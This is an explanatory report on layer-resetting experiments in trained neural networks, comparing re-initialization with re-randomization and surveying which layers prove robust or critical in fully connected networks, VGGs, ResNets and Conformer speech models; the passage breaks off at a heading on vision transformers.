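# Resetting Single Layers of Trained Neural Networks: Robust and Critical Layers

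## Layers, starting weights and the question behind resetting

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. Its output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are arranged in a sequence of layers. Training changes the weights in all the layers together until the outputs fit a set of examples. In a layer resetting experiment, researchers take a trained network, undo one layer's training by giving that layer random weights again, leave every other layer as it is, and measure how much worse the network performs. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) introduced the experiment in this form and found that the drop in performance depends heavily on which layer is reset.

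### Layers and weights

In the simplest kind of layer, each unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers that come in, adds an offset and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. The usual function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. If $h_{d-1}$ stands for the numbers coming into layer $d$, $W_d$ for its table of weights and $b_d$ for its offsets, the layer computes

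$$h_d = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_d h_{d-1} + b_d).$$

Researchers write $\theta_d$ for all the adjustable numbers in layer $d$, loosely called its weights, including the offsets. "Below" and "bottom" mean nearer the input, and "top" means nearer the output. The numbers $h_d$ are the network's representation of the input at layer $d$, and they depend on the weights of that layer and every layer below it. Changing a bottom layer therefore changes what all the layers above it receive, while those layers keep weights that training fitted to the old numbers.

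### Training

Training begins from random weights. If all the weights in a layer started at the same value, its units would receive the same corrections and remain copies of one another. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, drew their starting weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 0.01. They warned that bad starting weights can stall learning in a deep network, and at first worked around this by training an 11-layer network and copying some of its layers into the deeper ones. Zhang and colleagues used a distribution that varies with the type of layer and the number of connections into and out of each unit. In either case, the random starting values contain no information about the training data, which makes them a useful reference point later.

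Training then lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the examples. For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which a small change in that weight would raise or lower it. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the downhill direction, over and over:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Zhang and colleagues trained every network for 100 epochs, mostly with batches of 128 images. For a training set of 60,000 images that comes to about 47,000 steps, each of which adjusts the layers together. At the end of each epoch they saved a copy of all the weights, a checkpoint. Checkpoint 0 holds the random weights from before the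 network saw any data.

Training error is the share of training examples that a trained network classifies wrongly, and test error is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in training. A network generalizes well if both errors are low. Most reset experiments use one of three public image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (small color pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes). Random guessing gives an error of about 90 percent on MNIST and CIFAR10 and 99.9 percent on ImageNet, so a network ruined by a reset should have a similar error.

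Two common additions to training matter here because they act on the weights or on the signals between layers. *Batch Normalization* (2015) introduced batch normalization, which shifts and scales signals inside a network to a standard mean and spread, using statistics from the current batch during training. Weight decay adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights to the loss, so each step also pulls the weights slightly towards zero.

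Zhang and colleagues left both out of their main experiments so that as little as possible apart from the examples would influence the weights. Leaving them out raised the ImageNet test error of their 50-layer residual network from 25.0 to 34.8 percent. They repeated part of the analysis with both in place, but Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, still objected that such clean conditions do not reflect practical training well.

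### More weights than the task needs

The networks of Simonyan and Zisserman had between 133 and 144 million weights and were trained on 1.3 million images, or roughly a hundred weights per image. This surplus of weights is called overparameterization. The term is loose because nobody can state exactly how many weights a task needs, but there is good evidence that the surplus is real. A 2017 study, which shares two authors with *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, found that large networks can fit a training set even when its labels are random. Such a network could memorize its examples, yet networks of the same kind generalize well when trained on real labels. Classical learning theory, which ties generalization to the size of the set of functions a model can represent, has trouble explaining this.

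Research on trained networks also shows that they have spare capacity. As Gavrikov and colleagues point out, engineers can remove large numbers of neurons after training without hurting performance, or train a much smaller network to reproduce the behavior of a large one. Resetting layers is a way to test where in the network that spare capacity is.

### Three kinds of network

A fully connected network uses only the simple layers described above, in which every unit receives every number from the layer below. Zhang and colleagues name theirs by depth and width, so FCN 3×256 has three layers of 256 units each, plus a final layer that produces one score per class.

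Convolutional networks suit images better than fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image and applies the same weights at every position, so it needs far fewer weights than a fully connected layer would. The VGG networks of Simonyan and Zisserman are the standard example of a plain convolutional network. They stack between 8 and 16 convolutional layers, nearly all with 3×3-pixel filters, followed by three fully connected layers. The signal has only one route through such a network, so it must pass through every layer to reach the output.

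Residual networks, or ResNets, add a second route. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, had noticed that plain networks got worse when they made them deeper: on ImageNet a plain 34-layer network had a validation error of 28.54 percent, against 27.94 percent for one with 18 layers. Their remedy was to group every two or three layers into a block and to carry the block's input $x$ around it on a skip connection, so that the block computes

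$$y = F(x) + x,$$

where $F$ stands for the layers inside the block. The layers then only have to supply a correction to $x$. With skip connections the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03 percent. He and colleagues also found that the corrections which trained blocks supply are generally small, a fact worth keeping in mind when a whole block goes back to random weights, because $x$ still gets through.

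After some initial processing, a ResNet has several stages, typically four, each made of multiple blocks. From one stage to the next, the image shrinks to half its height and width, and the number of channels (the separate feature maps that a convolutional layer produces) doubles. The input to the first block of a new stage therefore often has the wrong shape to add to the block's output. In the ResNets of most reset studies, that block's skip connection contains a small layer, the downsampling layer, which converts the input to the right shape. The other skip connections pass their input on unchanged. The number in a name such as ResNet-18 or ResNet-152 is the number of layers with weights.

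The block structure of a ResNet makes "one layer" ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues reset a whole residual block at once and treat it as a single layer. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, reset one module at a time, where a module is a single linear transformation, such as a convolution. A layer and a module are the same thing in a VGG network but not in a ResNet, so two studies of the same ResNet can disagree simply because one reset more weights at a time.

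### The question

Training computes a correction for every layer at every step. Does the trained network depend on all of those changes?

Resetting a layer might be expected to harm the network, because the layers adjusted to one another during training, and a layer with random weights gives the layers above it inputs unlike those they received at the end of training. On the other hand, a gradient only describes how a small change to a weight would affect the loss on one batch, with every other weight held at its current value. A change that helped early on may no longer matter after thousands of further steps in which the other layers changed too. Theory on extremely wide networks, in which the weights move only slowly during training, might also lead one to expect all layers to tolerate a reset about equally well.

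In a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues found that resetting the bottom layer to its starting values ruined the network. Resetting any one of the layers above it did almost no harm, even though training had changed those layers' weights too.

A harmless reset of one layer means only that the network can do without that layer's training so long as the other layers keep theirs. It does not show that two such layers could be reset together, or that the network would have trained equally well with that layer fixed at its random values. Resetting a layer also differs from deleting it, because the reset layer still multiplies its input by a table of random numbers and applies the ReLU, which mixes up the signal without necessarily destroying the information in it.

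If weights can be reset to their starting values without hurting the network's performance, the network doesn't need the changes training made to them. If this result holds widely, a count of all the weights would overstate how much the network learned from its training set, which is relevant to the puzzle about surplus weights.

### Names for the same thing

Zhang and colleagues first posted their paper in February 2019, and its terms have changed since. The May 2019 revision calls a layer "ambient" if resetting it hurts performance little and "critical" if resetting it hurts performance a lot. The version that Zhang, Bengio and Singer presented at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning that year replaces "ambient" with "robust", as does the final version, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2022), in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Later authors all kept "critical",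 but they took their term for the other layers from different versions or made up their own. Zhou, Guliani and colleagues (2021) extended the experiment to speech recognition in *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* and kept "ambient", while *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) uses "robust".

| Work | Reset costs little | Reset costs much | What goes back at one time |
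|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, May 2019 | ambient | critical | a layer or a whole residual block |
| Chatterji and colleagues, 2019 | non-critical | critical | a single module |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2021 | ambient | critical | a whole encoder layer, made of several modules |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | robust | critical | a layer or a whole residual block |
| *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, 2023 | robust | critical | a layer or a group of layers |
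| Gavrikov and colleagues, 2024 | auxiliary | critical | a single convolutional or fully connected layer |

In the rest of this report, "robust" and "critical" refer to the two ends of a scale, with no agreed threshold between them. Zhang and colleagues thought the contrast in their networks was too sharp to need a threshold, whereas Gavrikov and colleagues found that most layers were somewhere in between.

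Both words have other uses in the same literature. A "robust model" is usually one that resists adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. A robust layer, by contrast, is one that withstands changes to its weights. Gavrikov and colleagues observed that models trained to resist adversarial examples have a high share of critical layers, so a robust model may have few robust layers.

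"Critical" is more easily misunderstood, because physicists use it for a system at a phase transition and some researchers apply that idea to neural networks. *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) studies networks with purely random weights and describes a transition between order and chaos that depends on how widely the weights and offsets vary. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses statistical mechanics to study the boundary between the two phases. *AutoInit* (2022) puts the idea to practical use, defining a "critical initialization" as a choice of starting weights that keeps gradients from exploding or vanishing as they pass from block to block at the start of training. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) reports that ResNets operate near a critical point, in an analysis that does not consider training.

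All four of these works describe how signals travel through a whole network before training. A critical layer in the reset sense is a single layer of a trained network, and the only test for it is to reset that layer's weights to their starting values and count the errors.

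## Two ways to reset a layer: to its starting values or to new random ones

A researcher can reset a trained layer by restoring the random weights it started with or by drawing new ones from the same distribution. Neither set of weights contains any information about the training data, but the two resets can have different effects. In a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, restoring the starting weights does little harm to performance for most layers, while drawing new weights does substantial harm for every layer.

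### The resets in symbols

Suppose a network has $D$ layers and trains for $T$ epochs. Let $\theta_d^t$ be the weights of layer $d$ at the end of epoch $t$, so $\theta_d^0$ is the layer's weights at checkpoint 0 and $\theta_d^T$ is its trained weights. The trained network is the list $(\theta_1^T, \ldots, \theta_D^T)$, and every reset replaces one entry.

Re-initialization resets layer $d$ to its own starting values, $\theta_d^T \leftarrow \theta_d^0$, while every other layer $j$ keeps its trained weights $\theta_j^T$.

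Rewinding uses the layer's values from any earlier checkpoint, $\theta_d^T \leftarrow \theta_d^t$ with $t < T$, so re-initialization is the case $t = 0$.

Re-randomization draws new values $\tilde{\theta}_d$ from $\mathcal{P}_d$, the distribution used to draw the layer's starting values, and sets $\theta_d^T \leftarrow \tilde{\theta}_d$. The new values have the same typical size as the starting values but are otherwise unrelated to them.

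Researchers do not use these names consistently. Zhang and colleagues use "re-initialize" for returning a layer to any checkpoint, and *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) adopts their usage. That paper applies the test to agents that learn by trial and error, to compare networks of similar capacity trained on tasks of different complexity. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* calls returning a layer to a checkpoint "layer rewinding".

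In other papers, "re-initialization" often refers to something done before or during training. In *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022), it means resetting all the layers above a certain block partway through training and then training further. In *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (2021), "reinit" means giving a network new random weights after choosing which of its connections to remove, and then training what is left. Re-randomization also uses new random weights, but this is a different experiment because training follows.

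### The protocol

A reset experiment has five steps:

1. Draw starting weights for every layer and save them as checkpoint 0.
2. Train all the layers together in the ordinary way, saving a checkpoint at the end of each epoch.
3. Measure the test error of the trained network.
4. Make a copy of the trained network and overwrite the weights of one layer, either from a checkpoint or with a new draw.
5. Measure the test error of the copy without any retraining, then go back to step 4 for the next layer or the next checkpoint.

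If $E$ stands for test error, the cost of re-initializing layer $d$ is

$$E(\theta_1^T, \ldots, \theta_d^0, \ldots, \theta_D^T) - E(\theta_1^T, \ldots, \theta_D^T).$$

Zhang and colleagues call a trained network's performance after one layer is reset to its starting values that layer's "re-initialization robustness", and its performance after the layer is reset to new random values the "re-randomization robustness". A layer can score well on one and badly on the other, so calling it robust means little without naming the type of reset.

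Step 5 must exclude retraining because the other layers could otherwise adjust to the reset layer. The experiment would then measure how well the network recovers, and a layer could appear dispensable only because the other layers had compensated for the reset.

Re-initializing a layer requires the model's starting weights, which people who release trained models often leave out. Without them, an outsider can only re-randomize the layer. For this reason, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, could only re-randomize layers in a ResNet-34, a vision transformer (an image classifier with the architecture of a language model) and two versions of the language model GPT-2. They carried out both resets on Pythia-1B, a larger language model.

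The choice of error measure also matters. Test error depends only on whether the network's top choice is right, so a reset could change many of the network's scores, or swap some mistakes for others, without changing the error. Mason-Williams and colleagues therefore compared how their networks behaved before and after each reset, and report that resets that preserved accuracy also preserved function. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* instead measures accuracy on the training set, separately for correctly labeled and mislabeled examples, because it studies where networks store memorized examples.

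### A two-unit example

A small network can show how the two resets can have opposite results. Suppose a network sorts inputs into classes A and B, and its last hidden layer has two units. To keep the arithmetic simple, the units have no ReLU, so their values can be negative. They produce $(3, -2)$ for every input in class A and $(-2, 3)$ for every input in class B. The output layer multiplies each value by its own weight and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means A and a negative score means B.

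The output weights started at $(1.0, -0.5)$, and training moved them to $(1.1, -0.4)$. For an input in class A, the trained network computes $1.1 \times 3 + (-0.4) \times (-2) = 4.1$, which is positive and therefore correct. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Output weights | Score for class A | Score for class B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained: $(1.1, -0.4)$ | 4.1 | −3.4 | both correct |
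| Re-initialized: $(1.0, -0.5)$ | 4.0 | −3.5 | both correct |
| Re-randomized: $(-0.7, 0.9)$ | −3.9 | 4.1 | both wrong |

Re-initialization changes each score by 0.1 but doesn't change either sign. Replacing the weights with new random ones of about the same size flips both signs, so the network gets every input wrong.

A different random draw might have given higher accuracy. If the new pair of weights is equally likely to point in any direction, about 44 percent of draws get both classes right, another 44 percent get both wrong, and the remaining 12 or 13 percent get one right. The average accuracy over all draws is 50 percent, the same as guessing. A draw that suits the rest of the network is far less likely with ten classes and hundreds of units.

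### How far each reset moves the weights

Part of the difference between the resets is a matter of distance. Treat all the weights in a layer as one long list of numbers, that is, as a vector, and write the trained layer as its start plus the change that training made:

$$\theta_d^T = \theta_d^0 + \Delta_d.$$

Re-initialization removes $\Delta_d$ and keeps $\theta_d^0$, so it moves the layer by exactly the length of $\Delta_d$. Re-randomization removes $\Delta_d$, throws away $\theta_d^0$ as well, and puts an unrelated vector of similar length in its place:

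$$\tilde{\theta}_d - \theta_d^T = \tilde{\theta}_d - \theta_d^0 - \Delta_d.$$

When vectors have many entries and nothing to do with one another, they are very nearly perpendicular. In a layer with 512 × 512 weights, for example, the cosine of the angle between two independent random draws is typically about 0.002, where zero would mean exactly perpendicular. Lengths of perpendicular vectors combine by Pythagoras' theorem. If the start has length 10, the new draw also has length 10, and the change has length 2 and is unrelated to both, the two resets move the layer by

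$$\|\Delta_d\| = 2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{10^2 + 10^2 + 2^2} = \sqrt{204} \approx 14.3.$$

Re-randomization moves the layer about seven times as far as re-initialization does. It also changes the layer's direction much more. The cosine between the trained weights and the starting weights is 0.98, so re-initialization barely changes the direction, while the cosine between the trained weights and the new random ones is close to zero.

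A starting length of 10 is realistic. Mason-Williams and colleagues drew each starting weight uniformly from the range between $-\sqrt{k}$ and $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is one divided by the number of inputs to the layer, so a layer with 512 × 512 weights starts with a length of about 13. The change of 2 is only an illustration, and the comparison depends heavily on its size. With a change of 10, resetting to the starting values moves the layer by 10, and resetting to new random values moves it by 17.3. With a change of 50, the two distances are almost the same, at 50 and 52.

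The calculation explains why re-initialization can disrupt a layer much less than re-randomization when training has changed that layer only modestly. It doesn't explain why a network can work without the changes training made to a given layer, since a small change to the weights in a sensitive direction can do more harm than a large one in a direction that has little effect on the network's output.

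### Why the rest of the network fits the old start

The starting values also have a history with the other layers. During training, the correction for the layers below layer $d$ has to pass through layer $d$'s own weights. If $a_d = W_d h_{d-1} + b_d$ stands for the layer's values before the ReLU, the gradient that reaches the layer below is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{d-1}} = W_d^{\top} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_d}.$$

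As long as $W_d$ changes little compared with its starting values, this correction depends mostly on those values. The layers below therefore learn to produce representations that suit the random starting weights above them.

In the two-unit example, the output weights began at $(1.0, -0.5)$. To raise the score of an input in class A, gradient descent pushes the first hidden value up and the second one down, and for class B it does the reverse. The hidden values $(3, -2)$ and $(-2, 3)$ have the signs that this would produce. Had the output weights begun at $(-0.7, 0.9)$, gradient descent would have pushed the hidden values the other way and the network might have learned the task equally well, so the new weights are bad only for a network that was trained starting from different ones.

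The layers above the reset layer are also adapted to its original starting values. New random values may pass on just as much information, but combined in a way those layers were not trained on.

All this follows from how gradients work, and the experiments on MNIST do not isolate it from other possible causes. Mason-Williams and colleagues report that measures computed from data can account for the difference in performance between the two resets. They connect this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which proposes that a large network contains small subnetworks that can train well on their own from their particular starting values. On that account, too, the starting values still matter after training.

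### Results on MNIST

Zhang and colleagues first tested FCN 3×256. They reset its three hidden layers and its final layer one at a time, both to new random values and to the values saved at a series of checkpoints.

Re-randomizing any one layer reduced the network's performance to the level of random guessing. The researchers had expected this, since the output depends on all the layers in an intricate way. Resetting a layer to its starting values did severe damage only when it was the first layer. Resetting the second, third or final layer this way did little harm.

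The final layer is perhaps the most surprising of these, because it produces the class scores directly. After it is reset to its starting values, it computes the score for "seven" with random, untrained weights. It can still give the right answer if the earlier layers have learned to represent sevens in a way that those specific weights turn into a high score. New random weights don't match that learned representation, which would explain why the layer is robust when reset to its starting values but critical when reset to new random ones.

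Mason-Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale, mainly to test whether measures computed from the weights alone can distinguish good layers from bad ones. They trained 100 networks with five hidden layers of 512 units each, to an average test accuracy of 96.8 percent, and then reset every layer of each network in both ways. The two resets again differed starkly. Re-randomization severely damaged many networks, while many kept good accuracy after re-initialization, particularly of the third, fourth or fifth layer. Because there were 100 separate starting draws, one lucky set of starting values is unlikely to explain the difference.

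### Wider networks and a harder task

To find out what makes the later layers robust, Zhang and colleagues varied the width of the hidden layers. For each network, they re-initialized every layer except the first, one at a time, and averaged the resulting increases in error. They repeated every experiment five times with different random starting weights.

On MNIST, the average performance loss from resetting a layer fell as the layers got wider. Wider layers also helped on CIFAR10, though less clearly. CIFAR10 has the same number of classes and a similar number of training images, but is harder to classify. A very small average loss implies that nearly all the later layers are robust, but a moderate one could come from small losses across all of them or a large loss from just one.

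Zhang and colleagues interpret these results in terms of capacity, which is how complicated a function a network can represent. They suggest that a narrow network needs all its layers to represent the answer, while in a wide network with an easy task, training the bottom layer is enough and the later layers serve as random projections followed by ReLUs. A random projection multiplies its input by a table of random numbers, so each output is a random mixture of all the inputs. They take the difference between MNIST and CIFAR10 as a sign that a harder task relies more heavily on more layers, and suggest more generally that training limits how much of its capacity a large network uses.

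*Comments on “Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights”* (2019) cites a proof that layers with independent, normally distributed random weights roughly preserve the distances between data points. If two images are far apart before such a layer, they tend to be far apart after it, so a later layer can still separate them. This explains how a random layer can pass on useful information, but not why the old random weights work and new ones fail, since a new draw preserves distances just as well. That difference must come from how the original draw fits the trained layers around it.

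The width results might also arise simply because training changes wider layers less relative to their starting weights. Suppose a layer has $H$ inputs and $H$ outputs, and its starting weights have a variance proportional to $1/H$. The layer has $H^2$ weights, so the length of its starting weight vector grows as $\sqrt{H}$ and doubles from 256 to 1,024 units. If training changed both layers by the same total length, the change in the wider layer would be half as large relative to its starting weights. Re-initialization would then be a smaller relative change in wide networks, whether or not the later layers had become random projections in any deeper sense. A harder task might require a larger change at the same width, which would also fit the CIFAR10 results.

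Telling the two accounts apart would require knowing how far the weights moved at each width, but the width comparison gives only the errors. The phrase "random projections" also describes the later layers as a group, whereas each of these measurements reset a single layer and kept the trained weights of all the others.

### Do larger gradients explain the critical first layer?

The first layer of FCN 3×256 may be critical for a simpler reason. Gradients can grow as they are computed from the output back towards the input. If they do, training changes the bottom layer more than the top ones, so re-initializing the bottom layer undoes a larger change. Zhang and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt this explanation.

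They argued first that gradients growing from layer to layer should make sensitivity increase gradually towards the bottom, but they saw a sharp break between the first layer and the second. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the damage from a reset need not be proportional to the distance the layer moves. Suppose training moved the layers of a four-layer network by 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, from top to bottom, and any layer fails if a reset moves it by more than 5. The distances increase smoothly, but only the bottom layer fails. The 100 networks of Mason-Williams and colleagues also leave some room for a more gradual pattern, since the layers they single out for preserving accuracy when reset start with the third, not the second.

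The second reason is a direct measurement. Zhang and colleagues calculated how far each layer had ended up from its starting values, in two ways:

$$\frac{\|\theta_d^T - \theta_d^0\|_2}{\sqrt{n_d}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\theta_d^T - \theta_d^0\|_\infty,$$

where $n_d$ is the number of weights in the layer. The first gives the typical change per weight and the second gives the largest change in any one weight. Neither showed an obvious correlation with how well the layers tolerated re-initialization.

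This comparison is better evidence because, under the proposed explanation, larger gradients can make a layer more sensitive to re-initialization only by moving its weights further from their starting values. If a weight moves a long way during training but ends where it started, resetting it changes nothing. The comparison relies on reading plots of a small network by eye, and weight distance matches robustness more closely in some of the convolutional networks from the same paper. The comparison still counts against the simple version of the gradient explanation, at least for this network.

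The measurements fit better with the explanation that the same amount of movement does more harm in the first layer. Only the first layer receives the pixels, and every later layer depends on its output. Resetting it to its random starting values gives the layers above a representation that none of them trained on, and no trained layer below it can compensate. If a later layer is reset instead, the trained first layer still supplies features that separate the digits.

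The final version of the paper emphasizes how far layers move from their starting values more than the early discussion of MNIST did. In the 2022 abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that robust layers in many cases "hardly change throughout training". Where that is true, re-initialization is harmless because it restores values very close to the ones it replaces. It is more surprising when a layer has changed a lot and resetting it to its starting values is still harmless.

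The networks in the May 2019 revision were all image classifiers: fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets. According to Mason-Williams and colleagues, the journal version extends the finding to transformers, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers (image classifiers built mainly from fully connected layers). It also adds the text collection LM1B to the three image collections, so the difference between robust and critical layers is not limited to image classifiers.

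## Which layers turn out critical

Whether a layer is critical depends on its position, the architecture around it, the task and how researchers trained the network. In plain networks the critical layers are at the bottom, while in networks with skip connections they are scattered throughout. Harder tasks make more layers critical. A layer that is fairly robust in one trained network can be critical in another with the same architecture and training images.

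### Plain networks

The simplest case is the 100 fully connected networks that Mason-Williams and colleagues trained on MNIST. The networks' original test accuracy was 96.8 percent. The table gives the average drop in test accuracy, in percentage points, when each layer is reset alone.

| Layer | Reset to starting values | Reset to new random values |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden | 39.9 | 86.9 |
| Second hidden | 6.3 | 86.7 |
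| Third hidden | 1.9 | 86.6 |
| Fourth hidden | 1.4 | 87.4 |
| Fifth hidden | 1.7 | 87.0 |
| Final | 7.0 | 86.8 |

The first layer is by far the most sensitive to re-initialization, although the networks still classify about 57 percent of the digits correctly when it is reset to its initial values. Re-initializing the fourth layer reduces accuracy the least, and the loss is larger again for the final layer. Re-randomizing any single layer reduces accuracy to the level of guessing.

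Zhang and colleagues found a similar order in VGG networks trained on CIFAR10. The lower layers are critical and the upper ones tolerate re-initialization, though more layers are critical than in the fully connected networks. But VGG layers also get wider toward the top, from 64 channels in the first convolutional layer to 512 in the last ones. Wider layers tended to be more robust in the fully connected networks, so width may explain part of the VGG pattern.

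### Residual networks

Zhang and colleagues found that the critical blocks in ResNets are spread through the network rather than clustered at the bottom. The first block of a stage was often critical, while the later blocks were mostly robust. The researchers suggest thinking of each stage as a small network with a sensitive bottom and a robust top, like a VGG network.

Another possible explanation is the downsampling layer, which usually sits on the skip connection of a stage's first block. Resetting that block randomizes both paths through it, whereas in the other blocks the skip connection still carries the input past the random weights unchanged.

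An experiment by Zhang and colleagues on making classifiers harder to attack helps to separate the two explanations. Each time the network classified an image, they replaced randomly chosen blocks with ones that had random weights. They used ResNets with the downsampling layers between the stages, so every block, including the first of each stage, had a skip connection without weights. In a network with four stages of four blocks each, replacing one block at a time lowered accuracy on CIFAR10 from 90.1 to 89.6 percent on average. In a network with two such stages, accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

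If the first block of each stage had been critical in these networks, about one replacement in four would have reduced accuracy to chance, and average accuracy would have fallen by about 20 percentage points. The actual losses were small, which suggests that the first block of a stage is critical mainly because of its downsampling layer.

Later results on ImageNet complicate this. Gavrikov and colleagues reset individual layers of ResNet-50s and found that the downsampling layers are often critical. The first convolution in the same block is also critical in most of their models, even though resetting it leaves the downsampling layer's trained weights in place. So being at the start of a stage seems to matter too, at least in those networks.

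### Why a random block can be harmless

In the networks Zhang and colleagues studied, residual blocks that tolerate re-initialization generally tolerate re-randomization too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the skip connection dominates the block's output, so the random weights have little influence on it. The final layer does not tolerate re-randomization.

A trained block outputs $x + F(x)$, and a re-randomized one outputs $x + \tilde{F}(x)$, where $\tilde{F}$ stands for the same layers with new random weights. The reset therefore changes the output by

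$$\tilde{F}(x) - F(x).$$

Suppose $x$ has length 10, the trained and random corrections each have length 1, and all three are perpendicular to one another. Replacing the trained correction with the random one changes the output by $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$, and the cosine between the old and new outputs is $100/101$, or about 0.99. The layers above therefore receive almost the same signal as before. A plain layer doesn't add $x$ to its output, so its old and new outputs before the ReLU are computed entirely with two unrelated sets of weights, and the cosine between them can be close to zero.

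A small trained correction does not guarantee that a block survives re-randomization. If the random weights in the example produced a correction of length 10, the reset would badly disturb the signal even though the trained block had hardly altered it. The outcome also depends on the size of the random weights and on any normalization inside the block.

### Harder tasks and deeper networks

To compare tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNets of the same depths on CIFAR10 and ImageNet. They re-initialized one block at a time and averaged the resulting test errors, leaving out the first block of each stage.

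| Network | CIFAR10 error, intact | CIFAR10 error, one block reset | ImageNet error, intact | ImageNet error, one block reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 34.7% | 38.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 8.5% | 8.9% | 32.8% | 33.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 31.7% | 32.4% |

At each depth, resetting a block raises the error by roughly three times as many points on average on ImageNet as on CIFAR10. The increase varies widely between blocks. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the standard deviation is 5.4 points, more than the average increase of 3.8, so a few blocks probably account for much of the increase. The effect of the task is clearest in the smaller networks. In ResNet-18, many blocks that were robust on CIFAR10 became sensitive on ImageNet, even though their skip connections pass the input on unchanged.

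Depth has the opposite effect. The average covers 29 blocks in ResNet-101 and 46 in ResNet-152. Multiplying the number of blocks by the average increase on ImageNet gives about 31 points for both networks, so the 17 extra blocks add almost nothing to the total. This total is only for comparing the averages, since the increases from separate resets need not add up when the blocks are reset together. The result fits the view that a task needs a certain amount of trained computation and that further blocks are mostly surplus.

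ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR10 and about 26 times as many training images, and the images are much larger. Zhang and colleagues did not vary these factors one at a time, so comparing the two tasks cannot show what makes ImageNet more demanding.

### One module at a time

When Chatterji and colleagues reset each module of a ResNet-18 separately, the training error barely changed for most modules. The clearest exception was the second of the two convolutions in a block in the network's second stage. The training loss and test error followed a similar pattern.

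They then checked whether this pattern came from their choice of training algorithm or starting weights. The pattern was similar when they replaced ordinary gradient descent with Adam, an algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight. It was also similar when they used Fixup, a way of choosing starting weights that makes deep residual networks trainable without normalization.

A network can have several critical blocks but few critical modules. It might do without the training of either convolution in a block but not both, which would make the block critical but neither module. A module could also be critical in a block that isn't, if a trained convolution amplifies the output of a random one beside it more than a second random convolution would. The number of critical blocks is therefore a poor guide to the number of critical modules.

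### Speech recognition

Zhou and colleagues ran the experiment on Conformers, speech recognition models that combine convolutions with attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate different parts of its input. They trained models with about 10, 31 and 119 million weights, five times each, on about 960 hours of read English. Then they reset the encoder's 16 or 17 layers one at a time. The encoder is the part of the model that turns audio into a representation. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

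All three sizes had robust layers, but the larger models had more of them, and their layers behaved more consistently across the five runs. In the largest model, several layers could be reset to new random weights in every run while the word error rate stayed close to that of the intact model. In the smallest model, the increase in word error rate from resetting the same layer varied more between training runs. For small networks, the layers that appear critical in a single run may therefore depend partly on that run.

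In Conformers, resetting a layer to its starting values usually gave only slightly better results than replacing its weights with new random ones, and the pattern across layers was similar. In the fully connected networks, by contrast, whether most layers counted as robust depended on which reset was used. Conformers have skip connections around the modules inside each layer, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that these help preserve the model's predictions after a reset. Conformers and ResNets otherwise have little in common, so their similarity here supports the arithmetic above.

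In the Conformers, however, the higher encoder layers were more often critical, whereas in VGG networks the lower ones are. The two results are not quite comparable, because Zhou and colleagues reset only the encoder's repeated Conformer layers, and other layers process the audio before it reaches the first of these. They also repeated the resets at several points during training. They found that the robust layers were more scattered early on and became clearly separated from the critical ones only later.

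Zhou and colleagues tested whether the distinction has practical value by using it to decide where to save computation in federated learning. In federated learning, many devices, such as phones, train a shared model without sending their data to a server. These devices have little memory, so each one can train a smaller version of the model that leaves out a random part of some layers. This technique is called federated dropout. The researchers trained a Conformer on about 373,000 hours of speech from several sources, then adapted it to short utterances in a simulation of federated learning. During the adaptation, they applied 50 percent dropout to only a few encoder layers.

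| Layers with dropout | Word error rate, most robust layers | Word error rate, most critical layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| Three | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Four | 6.6 | 7.3 |

Choosing the robust layers lowered the error by 7 to 10 percent on these figures, slightly less than the 11 to 12 percent that Zhou and colleagues state in their text. It also omitted slightly more weights in each case. Dropout on the four most robust layers gave a word error rate of 6.6 and omitted 12 percent of the weights. Applying 20 percent dropout to the whole encoder gave the same error rate and omitted 11 percent. Knowing which layers are critical helped to avoid a bad choice of layers, but gave only a small advantage over treating all layers alike.

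### Vision transformers

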